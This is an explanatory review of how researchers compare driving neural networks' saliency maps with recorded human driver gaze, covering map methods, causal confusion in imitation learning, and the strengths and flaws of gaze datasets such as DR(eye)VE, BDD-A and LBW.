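# Human driver gaze as a reference for judging what driving networks attend to

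## Why a network's attention is compared with a driver's gaze

Researchers who study self-driving cars sometimes compare where a human driver looked in a road scene with the parts of the camera image that a neural network responded to when it steered or braked in the same scene. They hope the comparison will show whether the network's driving depends on relevant parts of the scene.

A car controlled by a neural network may brake at a crossing as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. An engineer who reviews the recording can see that braking was right, but not whether the pedestrian caused it. The network may have responded to the car ahead slowing down, or to the crossing's painted stripes alone, because stripes and braking often occurred together in the training data. In either case, the car may fail to brake for the next pedestrian, who steps out where there are no stripes and no car ahead.

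### What a driving network is

A driving network is a neural network that turns camera images, and sometimes other inputs, into steering, speed or a planned path. Older designs use separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so an engineer can test the pedestrian detector by itself. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that a network that learns the whole task at once has no interfaces between modules to test.

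PilotNet is a small, early example. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues built it at the chip maker NVIDIA and described it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). It takes one frame from a front camera and outputs one number, 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. This value is zero on a straight road, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. Five convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image to pick out patterns, feed three further layers that compute the steering value. The network has about 250,000 parameters and 27 million connections.

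The engineer could print all 250,000 parameters and still not understand the network, because each parameter has its effect only in combination with many others. Bojarski and colleagues could not clearly separate the part of the network that extracts features from the part that steers. The individual units do not help much either. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that a single neuron typically encodes several unrelated features, so there may be no "pedestrian" unit whose value she could look up.

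Newer networks take in more than the image. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built one that combines a front-camera frame with the car's recent motion and a route command (left, straight or right). It proposes a set of paths, scores each one and picks the best. What such networks respond to now matters outside the laboratory, because companies such as Wayve are putting learned end-to-end driving on public streets.

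### Four ways to make a network map

The engineer cannot answer the question from the parameters, so researchers use a network map, an image-sized map of how strongly each region matters to the network by some chosen measure. These measures differ a good deal in what they detect.

**Attention weights.** Many current networks are transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. The network of Gagvani and colleagues uses one extra list, the query, which starts with only the route command and past motion and then takes in visual information in four rounds. In each round, the network scores every patch against the query, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the patches' contents into the query in those proportions. An analyst can lay these weights over the image to make a map with almost no extra work. A high weight means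 that a patch contributed heavily to the mix in that round, but later layers may not have used that contribution.

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) made maps for PilotNet from the activations in its convolutional layers. They averaged the activations in each layer, enlarged the average from the top layer to the size of the layer below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the input image. Only regions that activated every layer remain in the map. The calculation doesn't use the steering value, so two networks with the same convolutional layers but different steering layers would produce the same map. The team therefore checked separately that shifting the highlighted pixels changed the steering.

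**Gradients and relevance.** These methods start from the output and work backwards. The simplest takes the derivative of the output *y* with respect to each pixel, which gives the change in *y* for a very small change in that pixel. Such maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a widely used refinement by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the last convolutional layer instead. That layer consists of many feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid of responses to one kind of pattern. The method averages the derivative of *y* over the *Z* cells of each grid to get a weight, then adds up the grids by weight and discards negative values:

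$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues designed this rule for classifiers, where a positive value means evidence for "dog". With a steering output, where positive means right, the rule would keep the regions that push the car right and drop those that push it left, so an analyst has to decide how to handle the sign. A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output itself among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels.

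**Blurring.** The most direct method alters the image and watches the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed it for networks that play video games. They blur a small area around a point (*i*, *j*), run the network again, and score the point by the size of the change:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(I) - f(I'_{ij})\rVert^2$$

Here *f* is the network's output before its final normalisation, *I* the original frame and *I′* the blurred one. The method uses a blur because a grey patch would add edges and colours to which the network might respond. It needs one run of the network per point, whereas a gradient map needs a single backward pass. In driving, several cameras may see the same object, so when Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues applied the method to a driving network with three overlapping views in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating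 Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, they also had to blur the matching area in the neighbouring view.

All of these maps cover only the image, but part of the network's decision comes from its other inputs. Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through their network under six combinations of route command and past motion, and measured how much each input contributed to the variation in the network's internal activity just before it proposes paths. The image accounted for 14.3% directly and another 18.5% through its interaction with the other inputs. The command and the motion accounted for the remaining two thirds or so. The exact split depends on the combinations, some of which must have been odd (a "turn left" command on a road with no left turn), so it is not a figure for ordinary driving. Even so, a map can be correct about the image and still leave out much of the reason for a manoeuvre.

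### Three things under one name

Writers on driving use "attention" for three different objects, and a good deal of confusion comes from swapping one for another.

An eye tracker records human gaze as fixations, when the eye rests briefly on one place, and saccades, when it jumps to the next. Researchers smooth the fixations of one or more people into a gaze map the size of the image. Standard collections of gaze data include DR(eye)VE, which was recorded on real roads, and BDD-A, which has over 1,200 annotated videos.

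A gaze predictor is a model that learns from recordings of drivers' gaze to produce a gaze map for new video. It does not drive, and its output, however accurate, is information about drivers. *FocusDrive* (2026) addresses both gaze prediction and planning but treats them as separate tasks. It defines gaze prediction as matching a driver's recorded gaze, and gives planning its own inputs.

In *Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction*, Hwu, Skorheim and colleagues (2021) used driver gaze from DR(eye)VE, maps from a general gaze predictor called DeepGaze II, and relevance maps from a network they had trained to predict steering and speed. Only the relevance maps concern the system that drives.

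Gaze can also be used either during training or only afterwards, as a benchmark. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026), which used photographs of birds and faces as well as chest X-rays, took the second approach, so any match it found had arisen without training the network on gaze. In gaze-supervised training, recorded or predicted gaze shapes what the network learns to respond to, so a later match is partly a result of that training.

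### From matching maps to sound reasons

Hwu and colleagues expected some overlap between gaze and network maps because a driver and a driving network face the same task, and both should concentrate on what it requires. Biswas and colleagues made a stronger assumption, that the pixels a driver looks at are a noisy approximation of the pixels that ought to cause the action.

Suppose the engineer finds a good match between her network map and the gaze of human drivers at the same crossing. The match supports the conclusion that the network braked for a sound reason only if the drivers looked at what mattered and the network map shows what the network's output relied on.

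Agreement, the measured similarity between a network map and a gaze map, shows only how well the two maps match. Drivers can look at things that do not matter, and they can notice things without looking at them, which psychologists call covert attention. Maps can also match because drivers' gaze tends to rest near the middle of the image, where the road vanishes. This centre bias raises the agreement score of any map with a bright middle. Hwu and colleagues found so many uneventful frames with gaze near the centre that they left them out of their comparison.

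A poor match with human attention also doesn't prove that a network relied on poor evidence. *GLIMPSE* (2025) compares human attention with maps of model attention for models that answer questions about images. In some cases, people looked at the players on a sports court while the model answered correctly from the court's surface and lines, which were also good evidence.

Even when everything on the engineer's list is true, a map shows only where the network attends. Motzkus and Bernhard object that it doesn't show what the network has learned to represent there. The pedestrian's outline, her shadow and the stripes under her feet occupy much the same pixels, so highlighting those pixels doesn't show which of the three the network represents.

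### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

Their example of plausibility alone is a system with an extra component, trained on human-written reasons, that writes out reasons for each decision. The text will sound right even though nothing ties it to the decision. The equivalent in a car would be a dashboard display that runs a gaze predictor alongside the driving network. It would highlight a pedestrian at the right moment even if something else had made the car brake.

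Biswas and colleagues give an example of a map that is probably faithful but not at all plausible. They chose one frame from Learning by Cheating, a driving network for the CARLA simulator, as an illustration. The car has stopped at a red light and will fail to start again when the light changes. Their blur-based map puts most of the weight on the base of the traffic light, where no driver would look for the signal. Because the method measures changes in the network's output, the odd result more likely reflects the network than a fault in the map. The team took it as a sign that the network had learned the wrong cue.

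Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement or human-made labels to test faithfulness, because both bring in people's ideas of what the model *should* do. By that rule, comparing a network's map with gaze can test only the map's plausibility. Stefani and colleagues treat gaze as ground truth and write of the "fidelity" of network maps to it. Other authors use that word for faithfulness to the model, but Stefani and colleagues measure how closely the maps match human gaze. The rule seems right for a map taken alone. Once some other test has shown that the map is faithful, though, gaze is a reasonable standard for judging whether what the network relies on is sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, so the engineer should ask whether a map is faithful enough for the case in hand.

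### The brake light on the dashboard

Most driving networks learn by imitation, which means they are trained to copy the recorded actions of an expert driver. Training pairs each camera frame with what the driver did at that moment and adjusts the network's parameters until its output is close to the driver's action. Nothing in this procedure separates the reason for an action from something that merely accompanies it, so a network may act correctly for the wrong reason.

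de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the danger with a thought experiment. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image that takes in both the windscreen and the dashboard. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. On the dashboard is a small light that comes on whenever the driver presses the brake. Both models fit the recordings well, but on the road only model B drives well. It has learned to brake for the pedestrian, and model A has learned to brake when the light is on.

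Model A's rule works in the recordings because a driver who is braking in one frame was usually braking in the frame before, so the light is already on. On the road, the network has to press the brake itself. The light stays off until it does, so the network never starts braking. This is called causal confusion, which means learning to act on something that accompanies the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the fault, because the light and the braking occur together there too.

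The dashboard is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's past positions. The networks with the record predicted held-out expert driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse. They had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the networks without the record, and needed 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30, although the collision figures varied widely.

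The human driver was looking at the pedestrian, while a faithful map of model A's attention would highlight the dashboard light. Comparing the two is appealing because it would reveal the fault before the car reached a road. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) goes much further and states outright that weighting a network's features by predicted gaze prevents causal confusion.

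The brake light, however, is a favourable case for comparison with gaze, because the true cause and the false one lie in different parts of the image. Biswas and colleagues also saw their network stop at a red light and then set off when the opposing traffic moved, although the light was still red. A driver waiting at that junction may well watch the opposing traffic too, so a comparison with gaze might not reveal the error. In the GTA V experiment, the misleading cue was the car's own past path, which the network received as a separate input, so a gaze map could not have covered it.

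## How driver gaze is recorded and turned into maps

To check her network against human gaze, the engineer needs a gaze map for the same camera frame that the network received. Researchers usually record gaze for these maps with an eye tracker, either worn by a person while driving or placed in front of people watching driving videos in a laboratory. The best-known datasets of each kind are DR(eye)VE, recorded in the car, and BDD-A, recorded in the laboratory.

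The classic eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye. It calculates the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil relative to the light's reflection on the cornea (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*). Before recording starts, each person must look at a few known points to calibrate the tracker.

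### One driver on the road: DR(eye)VE

The DR(eye)VE dataset, described in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017), contains 74 five-minute drives, or 555,000 frames. The eight drivers, seven men and one woman, were aged 20 to 40. They drove in towns, in the countryside and on motorways, by day and by night, in sun, cloud and rain.

Each driver wore glasses that tracked the pupils 60 times a second and had a small camera facing forwards. A second camera, on the roof of the car, filmed the road at 25 frames a second. The glasses give the gaze as a point in the picture from their own camera, which swings about whenever the driver's head turns. A driving network sees the road from a camera fixed to the car, so the team had to carry every gaze point over to the roof camera's picture. They did this in four steps:

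1. They lined up the two videos in time by hand, because the cameras ran at different rates.
2. For each pair of frames, they used SIFT, an algorithm that finds small distinctive patches of an image and recognises them again from another angle, to match features in the two views.
3. From the matches they computed a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix *H* that moves points from one image to the other. Some matches are always wrong, so they used a procedure called RANSAC, which fits the matrix to many small random samples of the matches and keeps the version that agrees with the most matches overall.
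4. They applied the matrix to the gaze point. In symbols, a point (*x*, *y*) becomes (*u*/*w*, *v*/*w*), where (*u*, *v*, *w*) is *H* times (*x*, *y*, 1).

A homography is exact only when the scene is a flat plane, so it is only approximate for a street. Palazzi and colleagues report that it still projected objects to the right place whenever they tried it, and they explain that the error stays small if an object is much further from the camera than from the assumed plane.

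At this stage there are only two or three gaze samples per frame, and none if the driver blinked. To get a map, the team pooled the gaze points from a window of 25 frames, or one second, centred on the frame in question. The car moves during that second, so a further set of homographies carries each point from its own frame to the central one. The map for frame *t* is then

$$F_t(x,y) = \max_{i \in \{-12,\dots,12\}} \mathcal{N}\big((x,y)\,\big|\,H_{t+i}^{\,t}\,p_{t+i},\,\Sigma\big)$$

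Here $p_{t+i}$ is the gaze point in frame *t* + *i*, $H_{t+i}^{\,t}$ is the matrix that moves it to frame *t*, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a two-dimensional Gaussian, a round spot that fades with distance from its centre. The spread Σ is the same in both directions, with a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of about 14 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. The team based this spread on the average error of the glasses when 20 people looked at test patterns 5 to 15 metres away. They then scaled each map's values to sum to one.

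Taking the maximum preserves brief glances, which an earlier release of DR(eye)VE had wiped out by smoothing the gaze over time. A traffic light that the driver glanced at for one frame gets a peak as high as the car ahead, even if the driver watched the car for the rest of the second. The map therefore shows where the driver looked within about a second, but it gives only a rough idea of how long they looked at each place and leaves out the order. Palazzi and colleagues defend leaving out the order by citing psychological studies in which the order of fixations within so short a time varied a great deal from person to person.

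In most frames the driver was looking at the road ahead. The team picked out the stretches in which the gaze map correlated weakly (below 0.3) with the average map for that drive. These came to 108,060 frames, about a fifth of the collection, and annotators sorted them by hand. Some were measurement errors. In others the driver was looking at something unrelated to driving, such as an advertisement, or at something of interest only to that driver, such as a sign on an unfamiliar road. The annotators labelled the rest "acting", on the assumption that the driver was looking away from the usual spot in order to do something, such as turn or overtake. The "acting" frames are the most useful in the collection for judging a driving network, although the label does not record what the driver was doing.

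### Several viewers in a laboratory: BDD-A

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, wanted gaze data from dangerous moments. Most driving consists of staying in lane or following another car, so a car with an eye tracker would have to cover a huge distance to record many emergencies. They also objected that an in-car tracker records only one location at a time, although a driver may be keeping track of several road users, and that drivers spend some of their time looking at trees, buildings and the sky.

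They therefore used existing footage from BDD100K, a large public set of dashboard videos contributed by many drivers. They chose clips in which the car braked in a busy area, and kept the 6.5 seconds before each braking event and the 3.5 seconds after it. This selection made the scenes much busier than those in DR(eye)VE, with an average of 4.4 cars per frame compared with 1.0, and 0.25 pedestrians compared with 0.04.

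Forty-five people with more than a year of driving experience watched 200 clips each while a desk-mounted tracker recorded their eyes 1,000 times a second. Their task was to imagine they were driving instructors in the passenger seat and press the space bar whenever they would have corrected the learner or warned of a danger. At least four people watched each clip. The team pooled the viewers' gaze data and smoothed it into one map per frame.

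Averaging across viewers means that if two are looking at the pedestrian and two at the car ahead, both appear in the map, while a tree that only one viewer looks at appears only faintly. The brightness of a spot in BDD-A therefore reflects how many viewers were looking there at about that moment, whereas in DR(eye)VE it shows that one driver looked there at some point within the second.

Reported sizes of BDD-A differ. Xia and colleagues give 1,232 clips, with 926 for training and 306 for testing. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024), in *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, counted 1,435 in the released files. The 203 extra clips are probably a validation set, which researchers use for tuning a model. Kotseruba and Tsotsos mention such a set and describe 90 clips as roughly half of it, which is consistent with 203, but neither paper explains the difference. Comparing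 results on BDD-A also requires checking which clips were used, because Kotseruba and Tsotsos dropped 135 of them for bad images, missing data or duplication.

### The same drives, in the car and in the laboratory

Xia and colleagues compared their method with the older one on 200 randomly chosen ten-second clips from DR(eye)VE, half with braking and half without. They collected laboratory gaze for these clips, so each had one map from the person who had driven the car and another from people watching the video. They used an object detector to find the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the frames, then calculated the share of them that each kind of map highlighted.

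The in-car maps covered a significantly smaller share. In one clip, the laboratory viewers looked at the car in front and at another car that suddenly backed up, while the driver's map highlighted part of a building.

This does not show that drivers neglect what matters, because the comparison sets several viewers against one driver, and several people together will look at more objects than one person can, whether or not they are driving. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that covert attention may account for part of the gap and that passengers may direct their gaze differently from drivers. Comparing the driver with one laboratory viewer at a time would have separated the effect of the number of viewers from the effect of the setting. The laboratory viewers may also have looked at more of everything, relevant or not. Xia and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking other people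 which map looked more like a good driver's gaze, and most chose the laboratory map.

To further support replacing in-car gaze with laboratory gaze, they trained a gaze predictor on laboratory gaze only, including the gaze for those 200 clips, and tested it on the in-car maps of DR(eye)VE. It did about as well as a predictor that Palazzi and colleagues had trained on in-car gaze. This is good evidence for ordinary driving but weaker evidence for difficult moments, because the result is averaged over all of DR(eye)VE, and in most of its frames the driver looks at the road ahead, as anyone watching the film would.

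### What the 2024 audit found

Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined how well four public datasets record what drivers see and do: DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, LBW (Look Both Ways) and MAAD. For LBW, 28 drivers wore eye trackers on real roads. MAAD reuses the DR(eye)VE videos. Its 23 participants watched them in a laboratory, along with blurred, rotated and otherwise altered copies.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos began their audit with the projection of gaze from the glasses to the car's camera. They drew 1,000 random pairs of frames from each DR(eye)VE drive, repeated the projection, and measured how far the results fell from gaze positions they had corrected by hand. For most drives the median error was within 20 pixels, not much more than the spread of the blots in the map. But over 13% of the frames contained outliers. Half of these were off by more than 200 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width, which can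 move the recorded gaze from a pedestrian to a parked car.

The errors were worst at night and in rain. They also grew as the driver looked further to the side, because turning the head blurs the glasses' picture and leaves less overlap between the two views. A low agreement score for a night-time turn may therefore result from misplaced gaze rather than from the network. LBW uses the same kind of projection and has visible errors when drivers turn their heads, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos could not measure these errors because the raw recordings were not released.

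They also found that blinks and saccades make up 27% of the gaze data in DR(eye)VE and 18% in MAAD. People see very little during either, so these samples can mark places the driver didn't take in. In DR(eye)VE, 3% of fixations were on the inside of the car, rising to 10% in some drives. When these fixations are projected onto the road image, a look at the speedometer appears as a look at an arbitrary patch of road.

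None of the cameras covers more than 120 degrees horizontally, while human vision with both eyes spans about 200 degrees without turning the head. At a roundabout in DR(eye)VE, for example, the driver looks through the side window at road outside the roof camera's view. In their corrected version of the data, Kotseruba and Tsotsos moved such fixations to the nearest edge of the frame. This keeps the direction of the gaze, but the image at that edge doesn't show what the driver was looking at.

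LBW is missing 26.5% of its frames, which breaks its 74 videos into about 11,000 two-second pieces. The missing share is highest during turns and lane changes (32–35%), where the data would be most useful, and lower during braking and acceleration (16–19%). Nearly 37% of the BDD-A videos have blur, reflections, obstructions or compression faults, and many end before the car reaches the junction or completes its turn.

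The audit added manoeuvre labels. In 81% of DR(eye)VE frames, the car was holding its speed and lane, standing still or speeding up. The figure was 78% for LBW and 46% for BDD-A. Braking takes up nearly half of BDD-A because Xia and colleagues chose the clips for it. Turns and lane changes did not exceed 7% in any collection. At the junctions, roundabouts and slip roads in DR(eye)VE, the driver had to give way 159 times and had priority 697 times.

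Those 159 cases are important despite being few. Because DR(eye)VE and MAAD share the same videos, Kotseruba and Tsotsos could compare the driver's gaze with that of laboratory viewers at the same junctions. The two were similar when the driver had priority. When the driver had to give way, the driver's gaze was concentrated at the left and right edges of the image, towards the side windows and mirrors, while the viewers' gaze stayed closer to the centre. At one three-way junction, the driver repeatedly checked the joining road, while the viewers mostly watched the middle of the picture or passing vehicles. The viewers could see only a small part of that road on their screen and did not have to pull out into it.

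This is compatible with the finding by Xia and colleagues that laboratory viewers looked at more of what mattered, because the two teams measured different things. Xia and colleagues counted cars, pedestrians and cyclists that were in the picture. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimate that only 27% of the turning, lane-changing and give-way episodes in DR(eye)VE involved another vehicle in conflict with the driver's. In the rest, the driver looked down a road to check that nothing was coming. A count of highlighted objects leaves out these looks at empty roads, even though drivers need them to avoid collisions.

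Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect that the laboratory gaze in BDD-A has the same weakness at junctions, but those clips have no in-car gaze to check it against. They also trained several gaze predictors on the collections, and all of them did worse on turns, lane changes and giving way. The correlation between these errors and how rare such scenes are in the training data was not statistically significant. They blame the missing side views and lost gaze instead, and doubt that more footage of the same kind would help much.

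For future recordings, they ask for videos several minutes long, a 180-degree view from several synchronised cameras, full data from the pedals, steering wheel and turn signals, and calibrated cameras so that gaze is mapped to the correct place in the video. They also want laboratory viewers to receive the same instructions as the drivers.

### What the newer collections repair

Gaze data on accidents was scarce, since researchers cannot ethically stage them. DADA-2000 contains 2,000 accident videos from public video platforms, with 658,476 frames in all. According to *DADA* (2019), 20 volunteers with at least three years of driving experience watched the videos while a laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze. An earlier paper, *DADA-2000* (2019), reports that at least five people watched each video. BDD-A used the same method, which has the same limits here. *What Demands Attention in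 Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, also reports inconsistencies in the DADA-2000 annotations.

*Where, What, Why* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds written explanations to existing gaze data. Its dataset, W3DA, takes all its gaze data from DR(eye)VE, LBW, BDD-A and DADA-2000. It contains 69,980 frames, each chosen because the scene or the gaze had changed noticeably since the last frame kept. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) received each frame with its gaze map overlaid and described what the person was looking at and why. Human experts checked and corrected the text. The explanations of why are typically about 24 words long.

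The drivers and viewers were never asked why they looked where they did, so each of these reasons is a model's plausible guess that an expert found acceptable. The model can also be wrong about what they looked at. In *From Scene to Object*, Ke, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model given the image and the map together tends to describe striking objects that are dark on the map. For G-W3DA, their own version, they had the model find the bright areas of the map before naming anything, then used a segmentation model to cut the map into a separate outline for each object. With such a map, the engineer could measure how much gaze the pedestrian received, apart from the crossing around her. The split is still inferred from gaze points that may be misplaced.

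For the planning part of FocusDrive, Liu and colleagues used hand-marked objects instead of gaze. Software and a vision-language model picked out risky scenes and objects, and an annotator chose the object that best explained the driving decision and marked its position. These marks are a cleaner target than gaze, but they reflect the annotator's opinion about what a driver ought to consider.

The largest new recording from real roads is UD-FSG, from the Indian city of Kanpur. Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty (2026), in *TransGaze-Object*, recruited 41 professional drivers, all men, but lost the data of six when a storage device failed. The remaining 35 each drove for about an hour wearing an eye tracker. Sharma and Chakraborty (2026), in *SGAP-Gaze*, report 373,488 pairs of images, one of the driver's face and one of the road, or nearly 21 hours at five pairs a second. Kanpur's streets are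 crowded with many kinds of vehicle, whereas an average LBW image contains four traffic objects. UD-FSG also labels the object the driver was looking at, and its gaze points reach the left and right edges of the image. A single forward camera records the road, so anything beyond those edges is missing, as it is in DR(eye)VE.

The face images were collected to train models that estimate gaze from an ordinary dashboard camera. If such models worked well, any car could supply gaze data without special glasses. At present, the model of Sharma and colleagues identifies the right object, or correctly reports that the driver is looking at the background, 60% of the time. Cao and colleagues reach about 80% for relevant objects on LBW, but only after calibrating their system separately for each sequence. These errors are too large for a reference used to judge driving networks, though they are tolerable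 in a system that monitors drivers for drowsiness.

*Can Webcam Gaze Constrain Mesa-Objectives in Driving Models?* (2026) describes a low-cost study in which 40 people watched 388 short dashcam clips and pressed a key at the start and end of each hazard. (A mesa-objective is a goal that a network acquires in training, which may not be the intended one.) The participants' own webcams recorded their gaze 10 to 15 times a second. At that rate, a whole saccade (a jump between fixations) can fall between two samples, so the data cannot cleanly separate fixations from saccades.

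*MOTOR* (2026) is closer to what the audit recommended, although its subjects ride two-wheelers. The riders wore eye-tracking glasses while three other cameras filmed, and the recordings include position and detailed motion data. In one example, a rider in fast traffic turns his head fully towards a roadside building. Averaging gaze over several viewers would remove a look like this.

| Collection | Whose gaze | Material | What it adds or repairs |
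|---|---|---|---|
| DR(eye)VE (2017) | 8 drivers on real roads | 74 drives, 555,000 frames | Public gaze data from real driving |
| BDD-A (2018) | 45 laboratory viewers, at least 4 per clip | 1,232 clips in the paper, 1,435 in the release | Busy streets and braking |
| DADA-2000 (2019) | 20 laboratory viewers, at least 5 per video | 2,000 videos, 658,476 frames | Accidents |
| MAAD (2021) | 23 laboratory viewers, 1 to 11 per video | DR(eye)VE videos and altered copies | Laboratory gaze for drives that have in-car gaze |
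| LBW (2022) | 28 drivers on real roads | About 123,000 frames | The driver's face alongside the road |
| W3DA (2025) | No new gaze | 69,980 frames from four older collections | Text on what people looked at and a likely reason |
| G-W3DA (2026) | No new gaze | Gaze maps from W3DA | A separate map for each object |
| UD-FSG (2026) | 35 professional drivers on real roads | 373,488 pairs of face and road images | Dense, mixed traffic and a label for the object looked at |
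| Webcam study (2026) | 40 viewers | 388 clips of 15 seconds | No need for an eye tracker |
| MOTOR (2026) | Two-wheeler riders on real roads | Glasses, three further cameras, motion data | More views and a fuller record of the manoeuvre |

### A driver with something at stake, or several viewers with nothing

None of these collections has several people's gaze for the same moment of real driving, because two drivers cannot be in the same place in the same traffic at the same time. Palazzi and colleagues accept that a map recorded on the road will therefore always include one driver's habits, which averaging cannot remove. In return, they get the gaze of someone who has to act on what they see and who could crash if they miss something.

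Researchers who show people film of driving can recruit as many viewers as the budget allows and average out their individual habits. But the viewers cannot steer, and they face no consequences if they overlook a cyclist.

A driving simulator lies between the two. In *CoCAtt* (2021), participants steer a simulated car themselves, so they at least face the consequences of their own driving. Palazzi and colleagues had decided against a simulator, citing evidence that controlled experiments are less mentally demanding than real roads and that this changes how people pay attention.

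The better choice depends on the manoeuvre. For the pedestrian at the crossing, the engineer is better off using gaze from several viewers, because one driver's map may leave the pedestrian out. If the network has to pull out from a side road, the engineer needs gaze from someone who was driving, and a camera with a wide enough view to show what that driver was checking.

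## What a driver's gaze shows and misses

Even a gaze map that places every fixation correctly is useful to an engineer only if drivers look at the things their decisions depend on. Psychologists have tested this assumption in cars and simulators for decades, and their results support it fairly well for planned manoeuvres but much less well for steering and sudden hazards.

### Gaze follows the task

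In *Learning Driver Gaze*, Li (2017) found that drivers' gaze in the DR(eye)VE recordings gathered more tightly around the road's vanishing point as the cars went faster. Li also split the drives into ten-second stretches and grouped them by how the car moved. When the car moved left or right, the average gaze shifted the same way. Drivers may have been looking where they were about to go, but in a bend the road itself also shifts across the image.

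An experiment can change a driver's task by instruction alone. In *The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements*, Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues (2012) had people in a virtual car follow another car at a set distance while holding an exact speed, and varied which task had priority. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a review of over 175 behavioural studies, reports that drivers check the speedometer more often when holding speed matters more than following.

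The theory behind such experiments is that a driver does several tasks at once but can take in new visual information for only one at a time, and relies on memory for the others. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* explains that the driver looks next wherever a look will most reduce uncertainty about a task, weighted by the reward for doing that task well. The theory predicts averages over many looks better than it predicts any single look. If drivers look at things that are both important and uncertain, they may not look at all at something important but predictable, such as a car ahead holding a steady speed, which is a problem for an engineer using gaze as a reference.

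Right of way matters too. *Confident but incomplete* examined T-junctions where the driver met two other vehicles, one that had priority over the driver and one that had to give way. It compared the gaze of drivers who went first without stopping with that of drivers who stopped, between 25 and 10 metres before the point of conflict. On approaches from the left, those who went first had about a tenth of the odds of looking at the vehicle with priority (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.28) and over five times the odds of looking at the vehicle that had to give way (5.53, interval 2.28 to 13.39). On approaches from the right, everyone who went first looked at the priority vehicle, and those who stopped looked at it in 92% of trials.

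On the left-hand approaches, gaze was closely related to the decision. But the drivers who went first were less likely to look at a vehicle they should have given way to. A network whose attention map matched theirs would give little attention to that vehicle.

Road signs and the type of approaching vehicle also affect gaze. In *Drivers' Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions*, Robbins and Chapman (2018) had drivers turn right at a simulated T-junction as a car, motorcycle or bicycle approached. Drivers directed a larger share of their gaze at the approaching vehicle at a stop sign than at a give-way sign. They looked at distant bicycles for less time than at distant cars and motorcycles, although cyclists are more vulnerable in a collision.

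Drivers usually look before they act in planned manoeuvres. *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (2023), which added manoeuvre and priority labels to DR(eye)VE, allows about one second between the look and the action. When the driver had to give way, it starts the episode at the first fixation on the intersecting road.

### Seeing without looking

The fovea, the part of the retina that provides sharp vision, covers only about 2 degrees of the visual field. Peripheral vision covers most of the rest, but it is poor at fine detail and at separating objects that are close together. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give the example of pedestrians waiting at a kerb. With peripheral vision, a driver can notice the group and which way it is facing, but cannot identify the people in it.

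Drivers can't make up for this by looking at everything in turn. *Effects of an Active Visuomotor Steering Task on Covert Attention* explains that after each saccade people need time to process the new view and plan the next saccade. When there is more to watch, drivers have to watch more of it with covert attention.

*Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022) reviews 60 studies of peripheral vision, 36 of them on driving. Drivers use lane markings in the periphery to centre the car, and do it less well when they can see the markings on only one side. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, experienced drivers can control the car using only peripheral vision, but they are then slow to react when the car ahead brakes.

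Drivers also use peripheral vision to keep track of other road users. After a single glance at a pedestrian, a driver can monitor her this way well enough to avoid a collision. Drivers can also time their response to an overtaking motorcycle by using a side mirror they aren't looking at directly.

Drivers can respond to a sudden hazard before they look at it. Vater and colleagues describe an experiment by Huestegge and Bröcker in which people detected a hazard 200 to 400 milliseconds before they fixated it and also responded before fixating it, so the fixation could not have caused the response. Gaze can still lead action by one second in planned manoeuvres, because a driver chooses when to pull out of a side road but not when the car ahead brakes. Bickerdt, Wendland and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the tracked line of sight*, also note that drivers rely heavily on peripheral vision in sudden,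 critical manoeuvres.

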